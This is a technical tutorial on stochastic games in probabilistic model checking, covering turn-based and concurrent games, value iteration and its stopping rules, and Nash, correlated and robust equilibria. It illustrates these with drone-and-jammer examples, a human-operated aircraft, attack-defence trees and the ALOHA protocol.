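A POMDP is a partially observable game in which the other player has no choices, so the undecidability result also applies to games. If an opponent chooses which gate to block, the model no longer gives the drone its initial belief of 0.5, so the belief update does not work as described. The correct belief then depends on the opponent's strategy, which the drone does not know. If the opponent's view is also limited, each player has to consider what the other may have observed.

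Partial observation makes it harder even to decide whether a player can win with probability 1. For a single agent, this takes exponential time in the worst case. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert proved in 2009 that it takes doubly exponential time when both players have only partial information. PRISM-games avoids these problems by assuming that every player can see the full state.

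## Games in which the players take turns

Suppose a jammer now decides which of the two gates on the drone's long route to block. The jammer waits until the drone has committed to a gate, then blocks that one. As before, the drone gets through a blocked gate with probability 0.4 at the east gate and 0.6 at the west. Both players see the full state.

By taking the short route, the drone can guarantee that it reaches the goal with probability at least 8/9, or about 0.889. To find this number, a model checker has to maximise over the drone's choices and minimise over the jammer's. With an MDP, it can only maximise or minimise over both players' choices together, and neither result is useful here. The maximum is 1, which requires the jammer to help by blocking the other gate. The minimum is 0.4, which requires the drone to try to fail too, by taking the long route and flying east.

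The same situation arises without any attacker. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* gives the classic example of a controller for a manufacturing plant, which has to respond to whatever happens in the plant's environment.

### Players, strategies and coalitions

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses the action there. Formally, the game is an MDP with a set of players N and a division of the states S into sets Sᵢ, one for each player i. An MDP is a game with one player. With the jammer, the drone model becomes:

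| State | Player | Action | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | drone | short | goal 0.8, crash 0.1, depot 0.1 |
| depot | drone | long | midpoint 0.9, depot 0.1 |
| midpoint | drone | east | at east gate 1 |
| midpoint | drone | west | at west gate 1 |
| at east gate | jammer | block east | goal 0.4, crash 0.6 |
| at east gate | jammer | block west | goal 1 |
| at west gate | jammer | block east | goal 1 |
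| at west gate | jammer | block west | goal 0.6, crash 0.4 |

A strategy for player i chooses an action after every finite path that ends in one of that player's states. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player. Fixing a whole profile leaves a Markov chain, while fixing only the drone's strategy leaves an MDP in which the jammer makes all the choices. An engineer who already has a controller can therefore use single-agent methods to find the worst attack on it, but finding the best controller requires solving a game.

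The logic rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards) extends the earlier property language with a coalition operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where C is a set of players. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥p [ψ] means that the players in C have strategies that make ψ true with probability at least p, whatever the other players do. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a human operator tells a robot to go east or west and the robot decides how fast to go. The first two formulas below come from their example, and the third comes from Kwiatkowska's *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (2016).

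- ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ P≥0.6 [¬crash U target]: the human can get the robot to its target without a crash with probability at least 0.6, whatever speeds the robot chooses.
- ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ Rmax=?{battery} [I=10]: what is the highest expected battery level after ten steps that the robot can guarantee, whatever directions the human gives?
- ⟨⟨1, 3⟩⟩ P≥1 [F end]: players 1 and 3 can together make the game end with probability 1, whatever player 2 does.

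The two ways of reading an MDP formula are special cases of the formula for a coalition C. If C contains every player, the formula is true when some joint strategy meets the requirement, which is synthesis. If C is empty, it is true when the requirement holds under every strategy, which is verification. For any coalition in between, the formula is true only if a suitable strategy exists, so checking the formula and finding the strategy are the same problem.

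The members of a coalition share one objective. They do not need to communicate during the game, because each can see the full state and follow its part of a plan agreed beforehand.

### Computing the value

To evaluate a formula with the coalition C, the model checker first merges the players into two. One makes all the choices of the players in C, and the other makes everyone else's. The result, called the coalition game, is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

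Value iteration then works as it does for an MDP, except that it takes the maximum over actions in the coalition's states and the minimum in the opponents' states. For the drone:

| Update | Depot | Midpoint | At east gate | At west gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8888 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

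At each gate, the jammer picks the smaller probability by blocking the gate the drone has chosen. The drone then picks the better gate, so the midpoint is worth 0.6. The long route from the depot is also worth 0.6, since an aborted take-off only delays the drone. The short route is worth 8/9, so it is the better choice. Without the jammer, when the last leg carried a 5 per cent risk of a crash, the long route was better.

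For reachability, both sides have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic. According to Kwiatkowska, once the values are known, the model checker can construct an optimal strategy in time linear in the size of the game. As with MDPs, the model checker must not choose an action that preserves the value but never makes progress towards the target.

The opponent's optimal strategy is often just as useful to an engineer, because it is the most damaging attack that the model allows.

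For a mission written in linear temporal logic, the checker again builds a product with an automaton. If it uses a parity automaton, the product is a parity game. Each state of a parity automaton has a number, and the automaton accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

Robust MDPs also fit this pattern, with nature as the second player. Kwiatkowska and Parker give an example in which a robot on a grid has a move whose success probability nature can set anywhere between 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ. The robot can guarantee reaching its goal with probability 0.5 − Δ by using this move, or 0.15 − 0.1Δ by going another way, so it should change direction once Δ exceeds 7/18 (about 0.39).

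### Who decides first

The value of a game is the highest probability that the coalition can guarantee. In symbols, where σ is a strategy for the coalition and τ a strategy for its opponents, it is

sup_σ inf_τ Pr(σ, τ).

Here "sup" and "inf" are the maximum and minimum or, if no strategy attains them, the limits that the probabilities approach. In this expression, the coalition chooses its strategy first and the opponents respond. If the opponents choose first, the value is inf_τ sup_σ Pr(σ, τ). Turn-based stochastic games are determined, which means that these two values are always equal.

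Two strategies prove this for the drone. If the drone announces that it will always take the short route, it still succeeds with probability at least 8/9 against any jammer. No drone strategy can do better than 8/9 against a jammer that announces it will always block the gate the drone chooses, so the drone loses nothing by publishing its strategy in advance.

Exactly one of the formulas ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩P≥0.9 [F goal] and ⟨⟨jammer⟩⟩P<0.9 [F goal] is therefore true (here, the second). If the drone cannot meet a requirement, the jammer has a single strategy that defeats every drone strategy, and the model checker can show the engineer that strategy.

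Determinacy means that it doesn't matter which player chooses a strategy first, but the order of moves within the game still matters. If the jammer had to block a gate first and the drone could see which one, the drone would fly through the open gate. The midpoint would then have value 1, and the drone should take the long route. An engineer who is unsure which side will see the other's move can model the opponent as moving second, which gives a lower bound, perhaps a very pessimistic one, on what the drone can achieve. Games in which neither side sees the other's choice need different methods.

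### How hard games are to solve

Deciding whether the value of a reachability game is at least p is in both NP and coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Here the proof is a memoryless strategy, for the coalition if the answer is "yes" and for the opponents if it is "no". Fixing the coalition's strategy, for example, leaves an MDP for the opponents, and a computer can check in polynomial time that they cannot push the probability below p.

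Solving stochastic reachability games is one of the few natural problems in both NP and coNP that have long lacked a known polynomial-time algorithm. Kwiatkowska reported in 2016 that none was known. The question is open even for games without chance in which the players compete over a long-run average or a discounted sum. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (October 2026) still described it as "a major open question". Those games can be translated into stochastic reachability games in polynomial time, so the stochastic problem is at least as hard.

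The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming published in November 2026 does not settle how hard turn-based games are to solve. The linear program for an MDP pushes all the values in one direction. A game would need an objective that pushes values down in the coalition's states and up in the opponents' states, and no linear objective is known to do both correctly. The known optimisation formulation is quadratic.

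There was some progress in 2026, however. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (Zwick, 2026) gives a better subexponential bound on the running time of a randomised algorithm that also handles stochastic games. Subexponential time grows more slowly than exponential time but can still grow faster than any polynomial. For games without chance, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* proves that a variant of strategy iteration (the game version of policy iteration) takes polynomial time on average under small random changes to the numbers in the input. This helps to explain why strategy iteration is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

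#### When to stop

Value iteration for games has the same stopping problem as for MDPs. Computing both lower and upper bounds on the value again solves it, but the upper bound is harder to get right.

Suppose the drone can fly a route that succeeds with probability 0.5, or ask a gatekeeper for permission to use one that succeeds with probability 0.9. The gatekeeper is hostile and can either grant permission or send the drone back to ask again. It will never grant permission, so the drone's true value is 0.5. Value iteration from above starts with 1 in both states. The value of the gatekeeper's state drops to 0.9, the better route's success probability, and then the drone's does too. Both values stay at 0.9 forever, because each state appears to be worth 0.9 as long as the other is.

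In an MDP, the fix was to collapse such a loop into a single state. That doesn't work in a game, because states in the same loop can have different values. If the two routes were swapped, the drone would leave by its own route, worth 0.9, but the gatekeeper, on its turn, would send the drone along the other, worth 0.5. Instead, the algorithm can lower every upper bound in the loop to the value of the best exit that the drone controls. This bound is still valid because the gatekeeper can always refuse to let the drone out any other way. In the original example, it immediately gives the correct value of 0.5.

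### An aircraft with a human operator

An engineer may not know what a human operator will do, even though the operator is rarely an enemy. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models an unmanned aircraft that surveys a road network with six waypoints. The aircraft does most of the piloting, while the operator steers the camera and decides whether the aircraft must loiter at a waypoint for better images. At three of the waypoints, the operator can also choose the next road. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the aircraft.

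The first models were MDPs in which the operator made every choice with a fixed probability. The chance of capturing a good image depended on the operator's skill and workload, and fell with fatigue after a certain number of tasks. The MDPs had around 60,000 states. One mission was to visit three waypoints, with each road segment taking 60 time units and each loiter 10. For an operator who captured good images with probability 0.9 under a low workload and 0.8 under a high one, the fastest strategy took about 400 time units and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones took at least 1,040 time units.

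In practice, an operator may redirect the aircraft for unforeseen reasons, which the fixed probabilities do not allow for. Feng and colleagues therefore built a game in which the operator could freely choose the roads at checkpoints and the angles at which the aircraft approached and left waypoints. This model was too pessimistic, because a worst-case operator could send the aircraft around the same three waypoints forever. So they added a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the aircraft. For the three-waypoint mission, the expected time was around 3,500 time units with no delegation and fell as the delegation probability rose.

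They set the delegation probability to 0.1 and computed the trade-off between mission time and visits to restricted zones at four levels of operator accuracy. The most accurate operator captured good images with probability 0.9 or 0.8, depending on workload, and the least accurate with probability 0.2 or 0.1. More accurate operators made shorter missions possible because the aircraft loitered less.

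Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they invented numbers that followed general trends in research on human performance. Even with invented numbers, the gap between 3,500 and a few hundred time units shows how much the result can depend on the model's assumptions about the other player.

The same kind of assumption would change the drone's decision. Suppose the jammer is active on only a fraction j of flights, and both gates are open on the others. The drone then gets from the midpoint to the goal with probability 1 − 0.4j if it flies west. The long route is better than the short one if j is below 5/18, or about 0.28. An engineer would need good evidence for any assumed value of j, especially because the jammer's operator might use it more often after learning that drones were taking the long route.

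Feng and colleagues also propose a compromise between fixed probabilities and complete freedom. An engineer uses data to estimate a few typical patterns of behaviour, each giving probabilities for the operator's choices, and in the game the operator can switch between these patterns or mix them. If one pattern causes the poor worst case, the engineer can collect more data on it and refine the model.

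### Attackers and defenders

The earliest security applications needed only an MDP. In 2006 Steel used one to synthesise attacks on the PIN-processing interfaces of banks' security hardware. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe these attacks as unexpected sequences of calls that help to reveal a PIN. The attacker is the only player because the hardware follows fixed rules, and probabilities represent the random PIN. The maximum probability measures how much the interface reveals about the PIN, and the strategy shows the designer which combination of permitted calls reveals it. As in the earlier example of guessing a four-digit PIN, the attacker's choices must depend only on what it has learned.

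When a defender can respond, the model becomes a game. Security analysts often describe such situations with attack-defence trees. The root is the attacker's goal, the branches divide it into smaller goals, and the leaves are basic actions of the attacker or defender. In *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker translate these trees into turn-based games. They give each action a cost and a probability of success, and divide the attack into phases. In each phase, the defender chooses a set of actions, the attacker sees the choice and picks its own, and the chosen actions succeed or fail according to their probabilities.

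In their small example, an attacker tries to infect a computer in three phases:

1. The attacker delivers a malicious file by e-mail, which works with probability 0.2, or on a USB stick, which works with probability 0.6. Trying both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68.
2. The defender runs an anti-virus program, which fails with probability 0.3.
3. The attacker gets the file to run with probability 0.75, and the defender's attempt to restore the system fails with probability 0.15. Both happen with probability 0.1125.

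The attacker's maximum probability of success is 0.68 × 0.3 × 0.1125, or about 0.023. An attacker that used only e-mail would succeed with probability 0.00675, so a security assessment based on e-mail alone would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

Their larger case is a warehouse that tracks its goods with radio tags. To remove tags, the attacker has to enter the site, get into the building and evade the security cameras. The defender can use barbed wire, biometric sensors, cameras and guards. The game has 1,072 states, and the best attack succeeds with probability 0.41.

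These two results can be calculated without a game solver. If only the probability of success matters, each side does best by trying everything it can, and multiplying the probabilities for the three phases of the warehouse attack gives 0.818 × 0.66 × 0.762 = 0.41. Costs make the problem harder, because an attacker may want to save money by stopping once an earlier phase has failed. Aslanyan and colleagues also used PRISM-games to show that some attack on the warehouse succeeds with probability at least 0.1 at an expected cost of at most 150. In general, a strategy in a game with several objectives may need infinite memory, but memoryless strategies are enough in these games because play never returns to an earlier state. Those strategies may still need to be randomised.

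The tool can present the resulting strategy as a decision tree, with rules such as "if the file arrived and the anti-virus program failed, run the file". This is easier for a security analyst to check than a table of states.

#### From catalogues to games

Attacker models can also take their moves from existing catalogues. *Formalizing Real-world Threat Scenarios* (Tavolato, Luh and Eresheim, 2022) defines a game in which the attacker tries to violate the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system and the defender protects it. Its information about attacks and defences comes from sources including MITRE's ATT&CK and CAPEC, two public catalogues of attack techniques, and publications by the US standards agency NIST.

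A follow-up, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Threats* (2023), lists 173 attack actions and 115 defence actions. Even one attack followed by one defence gives 19,895 combinations, and the number grows rapidly with the length of the game. The researchers keep the model manageable by applying it only to specific scenarios, so a result for one scenario doesn't cover every listed attack.

Games have also helped to find and fix weaknesses in designs where the other players are just self-interested. Kwiatkowska describes a study of an energy-sharing protocol in which each household postpones some of its electricity use when the price is high. The price depends on how many appliances are running across the grid, so each household's use affects the others. The analysis exposed a weakness in the protocol, which the researchers corrected by penalising households that did not cooperate.

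### Moves that the model leaves out

Model checking covers every strategy that the attacker could build from the moves in the model, including ones the engineer never thought of, but it does not cover moves missing from the model. The drone's guarantee of 8/9 depends on the jammer having no effect on the short route. If the jammer can in fact interfere there too, changing the probabilities to 0.4 for the goal, 0.5 for a crash and 0.1 for a return to the depot, a drone that keeps to its old strategy succeeds with probability 4/9, or about 0.44. If the engineer adds this move to the model, the best guarantee is 0.6, which the drone achieves by taking the long route.

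Giving the attacker another move can lower the value of the game or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so a model that omits one may make the system look safer than it is. Adding a move for the defender has the opposite effect, so a model should include only defences that will be available and work as described. The probabilities of success need equal care. Aslanyan and colleagues take them as given and call finding realistic estimates a research topic in itself.

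Assuming that both players see everything is cautious about the attacker, because a real attacker will usually know less and so can do no better. But it may overstate what the defender can do. A defender in the model can respond to an intrusion as soon as it happens, while a real one may not notice it for weeks. The real defender may then be unable to achieve the probability the model guarantees, even if the model lists every move correctly.

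## Games in which the players move at the same time

Suppose the jammer from the turn-based game is now slower and must start blocking a gate before it can tell where the drone is heading. The drone discovers the block only when it arrives. A turn-based game can't describe this situation, because whoever moves second sees the other's choice. The midpoint would be worth 0.6 to the drone if the jammer moved second and 1 if the drone did. When they move at the same time, the value is 0.76, which the drone can achieve only by choosing its gate at random.

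### Random choices

In a concurrent stochastic game, the players choose their actions at the same time in every state, and the combination of actions determines the probability of each next state. The game has a set of players N and a set of states S. In state s, each player i picks an action from a set Aᵢ(s), and δ(s, a) is the distribution over next states for the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Turn-based games are the special case in which only one player has more than one action to choose from in each state.

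At the midpoint, the drone reaches the goal with these probabilities:

| | Jammer blocks east | Jammer blocks west |
|---|---|---|
| Drone flies east | 0.4 | 1 |
| Drone flies west | 1 | 0.6 |

This is a matrix game, in which one player wants a high number and the other a low one. Always flying west guarantees the drone a success probability of 0.6, and always flying east only 0.4. If the drone instead flies east with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6p when the jammer blocks the east gate and 0.6 + 0.4p when the jammer blocks the west gate. The smaller of these probabilities is largest when they are equal, which happens at p = 0.4, where both are 0.76.

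The jammer has a matching strategy, which is to block the east gate with probability 0.4. The drone then succeeds with probability 0.76 at either gate, so no drone strategy can do better. In the earlier example with a hidden blocked gate, 0.4 was the belief at which both gates were equally good. That belief also gives the drone its lowest probability of success, so a jammer that can set the probability will choose 0.4.

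Strategies that pick actions at random are known as mixed strategies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that every matrix game has a value in this sense: one player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least the value, and the other has one that concedes no more. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, compute it by linear programming. If x₁ and x₂ are the drone's probabilities of flying east and west, the program is to maximise v subject to

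```
0.4·x₁ +     x₂ ≥ v
    x₁ + 0.6·x₂ ≥ v
    x₁ +     x₂ = 1,   x₁ ≥ 0,   x₂ ≥ 0
```

Each of the first two lines covers one of the jammer's actions.

The drone is no worse off if the jammer knows that it flies east 40 per cent of the time, as long as the jammer cannot predict the next choice. A jammer that could predict the drone's random number generator would always block the gate the drone was about to use. The drone would then succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, which is lower than if it always flew west.

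At the depot, the drone should still take the short route, which succeeds with probability 8/9. But if the jammer is active on only a fraction j of flights, the drone succeeds from the midpoint with probability 1 − 0.24j, so the long route is better whenever j is below about 0.46. The jammer is less of a deterrent when it has to guess the drone's choice, since the limit was 0.28 when it could see that choice.

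### One linear program per state

A larger game has a matrix game in every state, and the entries depend on the values of the next states. Value iteration fills in each matrix from the current values and solves it:

```
x(s) = val(Z),   where   Z(a, b) = Σ δ(s, (a, b))(s′) · x(s′)
```

Here a and b are the actions of the two sides, the sum runs over all next states s′, and val(Z) is the value of the matrix game. Each update solves a linear program for every state, which grows with the number of actions, whereas an update in an MDP only finds the largest of a few numbers. If the property has a deadline, the best mixed strategy may change from step to step.

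*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such a strategy for slotted ALOHA, a protocol that lets several users share one channel. The more users send in the same time slot, the less likely each packet is to get through. After a failure, a user waits for a random number of slots, and the range of possible waits doubles with each further failure up to a limit. In the example, one user tries to send a packet before a deadline while two others try to prevent it. The user should at first choose at random when to send, so that the others cannot time a collision. Once the others have sent their own packets or the deadline is near, the user should simply send.

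### A game with no optimal strategy

Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, use a game about a snowball. A runner is hiding and wants to get home without getting wet, and a thrower has one snowball. In each round, the runner either runs or hides while the thrower either throws or waits. In its simplest version, the runner gets home dry with these probabilities:

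| | Throw | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 1 |
| Hide | 1 | x |

If the runner hides while the thrower throws, the snowball is gone and the runner can get home safely. If the runner hides while the thrower waits, the players are back in the same situation, so this entry is x, the value of the game.

The value of this matrix is 1/(2 − x), so value iteration starting from 0 gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. These are the highest probabilities of getting home that the runner can guarantee with one, two, three and four rounds. With three rounds, the runner should choose with equal probability between running in round 1, running in round 2, running in round 3 and not running at all, because anything the thrower does defeats only one of these four plans.

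Without a deadline, the value is 1, but no strategy achieves it. A runner who runs with probability 0.01 in each round gets home dry with probability at least 0.99, though this takes 100 rounds on average if the thrower keeps waiting. Running with a smaller probability improves the guarantee but lengthens the wait, and with probability zero the runner never gets home if the thrower keeps waiting. In general, a player who wants to reach a target may only have strategies that come arbitrarily close to the value, while a player who wants to keep the game away from the target always has an optimal strategy.

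The usual stopping test for value iteration also fails here. The nth update changes the value by 1/(n(n + 1)), so with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ the iteration stops at the 1,000th update. The value is then still about 0.001 too low, an error about a thousand times the threshold. In other games the error can be arbitrarily large.

For MDPs and turn-based games, computing upper bounds as well as lower bounds makes it possible to tell when value iteration can stop. The method for turn-based games is hard to extend to concurrent games because it relies on optimal strategies, which may not exist there. Two published attempts were wrong. One could return upper bounds below the true value, and the other did not converge in games with end components. Grobelna and colleagues gave the first correct stopping rule in 2025, based on how end components nest inside one another. Value iteration can still need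 a doubly exponential number of updates in the worst case. Deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold needs at most polynomial memory, but the algorithms that achieve this are impractical.

### Players with separate goals

The players so far have been enemies, but two delivery drones approaching the same crossing just want to get their own parcels through. Each can go or wait, and they decide at the same time. The table gives the probability that drone 1 delivers on time, followed by the probability for drone 2:

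| | Drone 2 goes | Drone 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 goes | 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0.7 |
| Drone 1 waits | 0.7, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "Drone 1 goes, drone 2 waits" is an equilibrium because waiting would lower drone 1's probability from 1 to 0.5, and going would lower drone 2's from 0.7 to 0.2. "Drone 1 waits, drone 2 goes" is also an equilibrium, and the two drones' probabilities add up to 1.7 in both.

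The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If drone 2 goes with probability q, drone 1 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8q by going and 0.5 + 0.2q by waiting. These probabilities are equal at q = 0.5. When both drones go with probability 0.5, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, and each succeeds with probability 0.6, for a sum of 1.2.

Each drone can guarantee itself a success probability of 0.6 without any cooperation. If drone 1 goes with probability 0.2, it succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever drone 2 does, and this is the most it can guarantee. The mixed equilibrium is therefore no better for either drone than treating the other as an enemy, while both drones do better in the other two equilibria.

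#### Threats

A Nash equilibrium may depend on a threat that no player would carry out. Suppose that drone 1 decides first and drone 2 sees its decision. Drone 2 could adopt the strategy "go, whatever drone 1 does". Drone 1's best response is to wait, which gives it 0.7 instead of 0.2, and drone 2 then succeeds with probability 1. Neither drone can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if drone 1 went anyway, drone 2 would do better to wait.

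Model checkers search for subgame-perfect equilibria, which rule out such threats because the strategies must form an equilibrium from every state, including states that play never reaches if everyone follows them. In this version, the only such equilibrium is that drone 1 goes and drone 2 does the opposite of whatever drone 1 did.

#### The formula

The logic for turn-based games has an extension for separate goals. For the two drones, a typical formula is

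⟨⟨drone1 : drone2⟩⟩max≥1.7 (P[F goal1] + P[F goal2]).

The colon separates players or coalitions with different objectives, and the objectives follow in the same order. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is called social-welfare optimal if no other has a larger sum of objective values. The formula is true if such an equilibrium exists and its sum is at least 1.7. With "min" instead of "max", each player tries to minimise its objective, such as an expected time.

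The bound applies only to the sum, so the formula is true whether the drones succeed with probabilities 1 and 0.7 or with 0.85 each. An extreme bound, however, determines each probability. For example, the formula that Kwiatkowska and colleagues give for two robots on a small grid has a bound of 2, so it holds only if both robots achieve their objectives with probability 1.

To evaluate such a formula, value iteration stores one value per player in each state. At every update, it builds the one-shot game for that state, finds all its equilibria, and keeps the values from the equilibrium with the largest sum. Because it chooses separately in each state, the resulting sum may not be the largest possible for the whole mission.

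### Which equilibrium?

The two drones will reach the sum of 1.7 only if they agree on who waits. Suppose each manufacturer runs a model checker separately, and each tool returns the equilibrium in which its own customer's drone goes first. Both answers are correct, but both drones will go at the same time, and each will succeed with probability 0.2. The strategies in an equilibrium have to be used together, so the engineer has to install all of them or otherwise make sure that the other players follow theirs.

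An equilibrium value is therefore a weaker guarantee than the value of a coalition formula. A drone that always goes succeeds with probability 1 in its preferred equilibrium, but with probability only 0.2 if the other drone departs from the plan. The cautious strategy guarantees 0.6 whatever the other drone does. Equilibrium analysis suits a fleet with a single operator, or vehicles that all follow a published rule, but not an opponent whose goals the engineer has guessed, because the strategies may not form an equilibrium if the guess is wrong. The definition also considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so two players who change together may both gain.

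Kwiatkowska and colleagues use three cars meeting at an intersection to show how much the players' goals matter. The middle car's path crosses the other two cars' paths. A car that gets through safely scores 5, a car that yields scores −5, and each car scores −10 if all three yield. In a crash, a car scores −100 if it had the right of way and −1,000 if it should have yielded. In the best equilibrium, the middle car yields and the other two proceed. The researchers then changed a single number, so that the middle driver scores −4.5 instead of −1,000 when all three cars proceed. That driver now prefers a three-car crash to yielding. In the new best equilibrium, the other two cars yield and the reckless driver goes through.

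#### Shared signals

In both of the good equilibria at the drones' crossing, one drone does better than the other. The only Nash equilibrium that treats them equally is the mixed one, which lowers the sum of their success probabilities by 0.5. A shared coin toss treats them equally without this loss. If it comes up heads, drone 1 goes and drone 2 waits, and if it comes up tails, they swap. Neither drone gains by deviating, since an instruction to wait means that the other drone is about to go. Each succeeds with probability 0.85, the average of 1 and 0.7.

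Tossing a coin to decide which drone enters the crossing is a correlated equilibrium. Each player receives a signal from a common random source and has no reason to deviate from the action that the signal assigns. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but no pair of independent strategies can reproduce the coin toss, because drones that randomise independently will sometimes both enter the crossing.

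The tool PRISM-games can search for social fairness, meaning the smallest difference between the players' results, as well as for the largest sum. In the original version of the three-car game, the fairest Nash equilibrium gives scores between −9.9 and −9.3, hardly better than if everyone yielded. With a shared signal, such as a traffic light, either the middle car yields or the two outer cars do, with equal probability, and all three score 0 on average.

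The same happens in ALOHA when every user wants to minimise its own expected sending time. In the equilibrium with the lowest total time, one user sends first and the others take turns afterwards, so the last user waits longest. In the fair Nash equilibrium, which the researchers could compute only for two users, both decide at random whether to send, and their packets sometimes collide. In the fair correlated equilibrium, a shared signal picks the next sender. At first it picks each user with equal probability, but later it favours users with fewer failed attempts, because they have had fewer chances to send. The total expected time differs by less than 2 per cent from that of the equilibrium with the lowest total, so fairness adds very little time if the users can share a signal.

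### Limits of equilibrium computation

Without a deadline, an exact Nash equilibrium may not exist. The snowball game has none, because the runner has no optimal strategy, and an equilibrium in a zero-sum game requires one for each player. Tools therefore look for ε-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy. For the objectives that the logic allows, these exist for every ε above zero.

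For equilibria without a deadline, PRISM-games also accepts only a variant of stopping games, in which play is certain to end whatever the players do. A crossing at which both drones can wait forever fails this condition. Giving the drones a deadline avoids this restriction and also makes the computation exact. In formulas, a temporal operator can contain only statements about the current state, so a formula cannot directly express "visit the sensor and afterwards return to base". The original algorithms handled only two coalitions with separate goals, but a later extension removed that limit.

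The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of players and actions. With two players, finding all equilibria of a one-shot game is already hard enough that the tool passes the problem to a general constraint solver. With three or more, it goes through every combination of the sets of actions that the players might use with positive probability. Three players with five actions each have (2⁵ − 1)³ = 29,791 combinations, and each may require solving a nonlinear problem. The tool has to do this for every state at every update. Correlated equilibria take much less computation. For the same three players, the tool can find the one with the largest sum by solving a single linear program with 125 variables and 186 constraints.

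### Concurrent games with unknown probabilities

An engineer who estimates the drone's chances at a blocked gate from trial flights knows them only to within a range. Interval concurrent stochastic games, introduced by He and Parker, extend concurrent games to this case by giving each transition a range of probabilities, as in an interval MDP.

When the players have opposing goals, nature chooses the probabilities that minimize the value. Suppose the drone gets through a blocked east gate with probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and through a blocked west gate with probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Nature chooses 0.3 and 0.5. The drone's best strategy is now to fly east with probability 5/12, about 0.42, and the value falls from 0.76 to 0.708.

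He and Parker justify this calculation by translating the interval game into an ordinary concurrent game. After every joint action they insert an extra state, in which nature chooses the probabilities of the next step. Nature needs only the extreme distributions that the ranges allow, so it has finitely many choices. Nature and the drone's opponent have the same objective, so a single player can choose for both. The translated game has the same value as the interval game, and this value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players.

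The program doesn't need to build the extra states. For each joint action, it finds nature's worst distribution with the same greedy procedure as for interval MDPs and enters the result in the matrix for the current state. It then solves the matrix game by linear programming. If the property has a deadline, nature's best choice can change as time runs out. For example, with two steps left, nature gains by moving probability from "try again" to "stuck forever", but on the last step the two are equally bad for the player.

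He and Parker also state that both players always have optimal memoryless strategies when there is no deadline. The snowball game is a counterexample for the player who wants to reach a target, since it is an interval game in which every range contains a single number. Their result about values does not depend on this claim. In such cases, an engineer can expect the synthesised strategy to be only near-optimal.

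#### Robust equilibria

For players with separate goals, He and Parker use robust Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies that remain an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the ranges. This is more demanding than a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a drone has to choose between two landing pads, and its probability of landing safely at each is between 0.8 and 0.9. Either choice guarantees a probability of at least 0.8. But if the drone chooses the north pad, the true probabilities may be 0.8 there and 0.9 at the south pad, so it would gain by switching. The same problem arises if it chooses the south pad or picks a pad at random. No strategy is best for all values in the ranges, so there is no robust equilibrium, although an ordinary equilibrium exists for every fixed pair of values. One of He and Parker's examples has this structure.

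Suppose the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in the drones' crossing example may each be wrong by up to 0.1. "Drone 1 goes, drone 2 waits" is still an equilibrium, because drone 1 gets 1 by going and at most 0.6 by waiting, while drone 2 gets at least 0.6 by waiting and at most 0.3 by going. The mixed equilibrium fails, because it requires going and waiting to be exactly equally good. With the least favourable values, a drone could gain 0.075 by switching to a single action. An engineer who needs a robust equilibrium should probably prefer one in which each player has a clear best action.

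To find robust equilibria, He and Parker make nature a third player who minimises the sum of the other two players' results. Every robust equilibrium is also an equilibrium of this three-player game. But the three-player game can have others, as one of their examples shows:

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 picks B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

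Here nature chooses p between 0.2 and 0.4. If both players pick B, their payoffs sum to 1 + p, so nature minimises the sum by setting p to 0.2, and the players get 0.4 and 0.8. Neither gains by switching to A, so the outcome is an equilibrium when nature minimises the sum. It is not robust, because if p were 0.4, player 2 would get 0.6 from B and could get 0.7 by switching.

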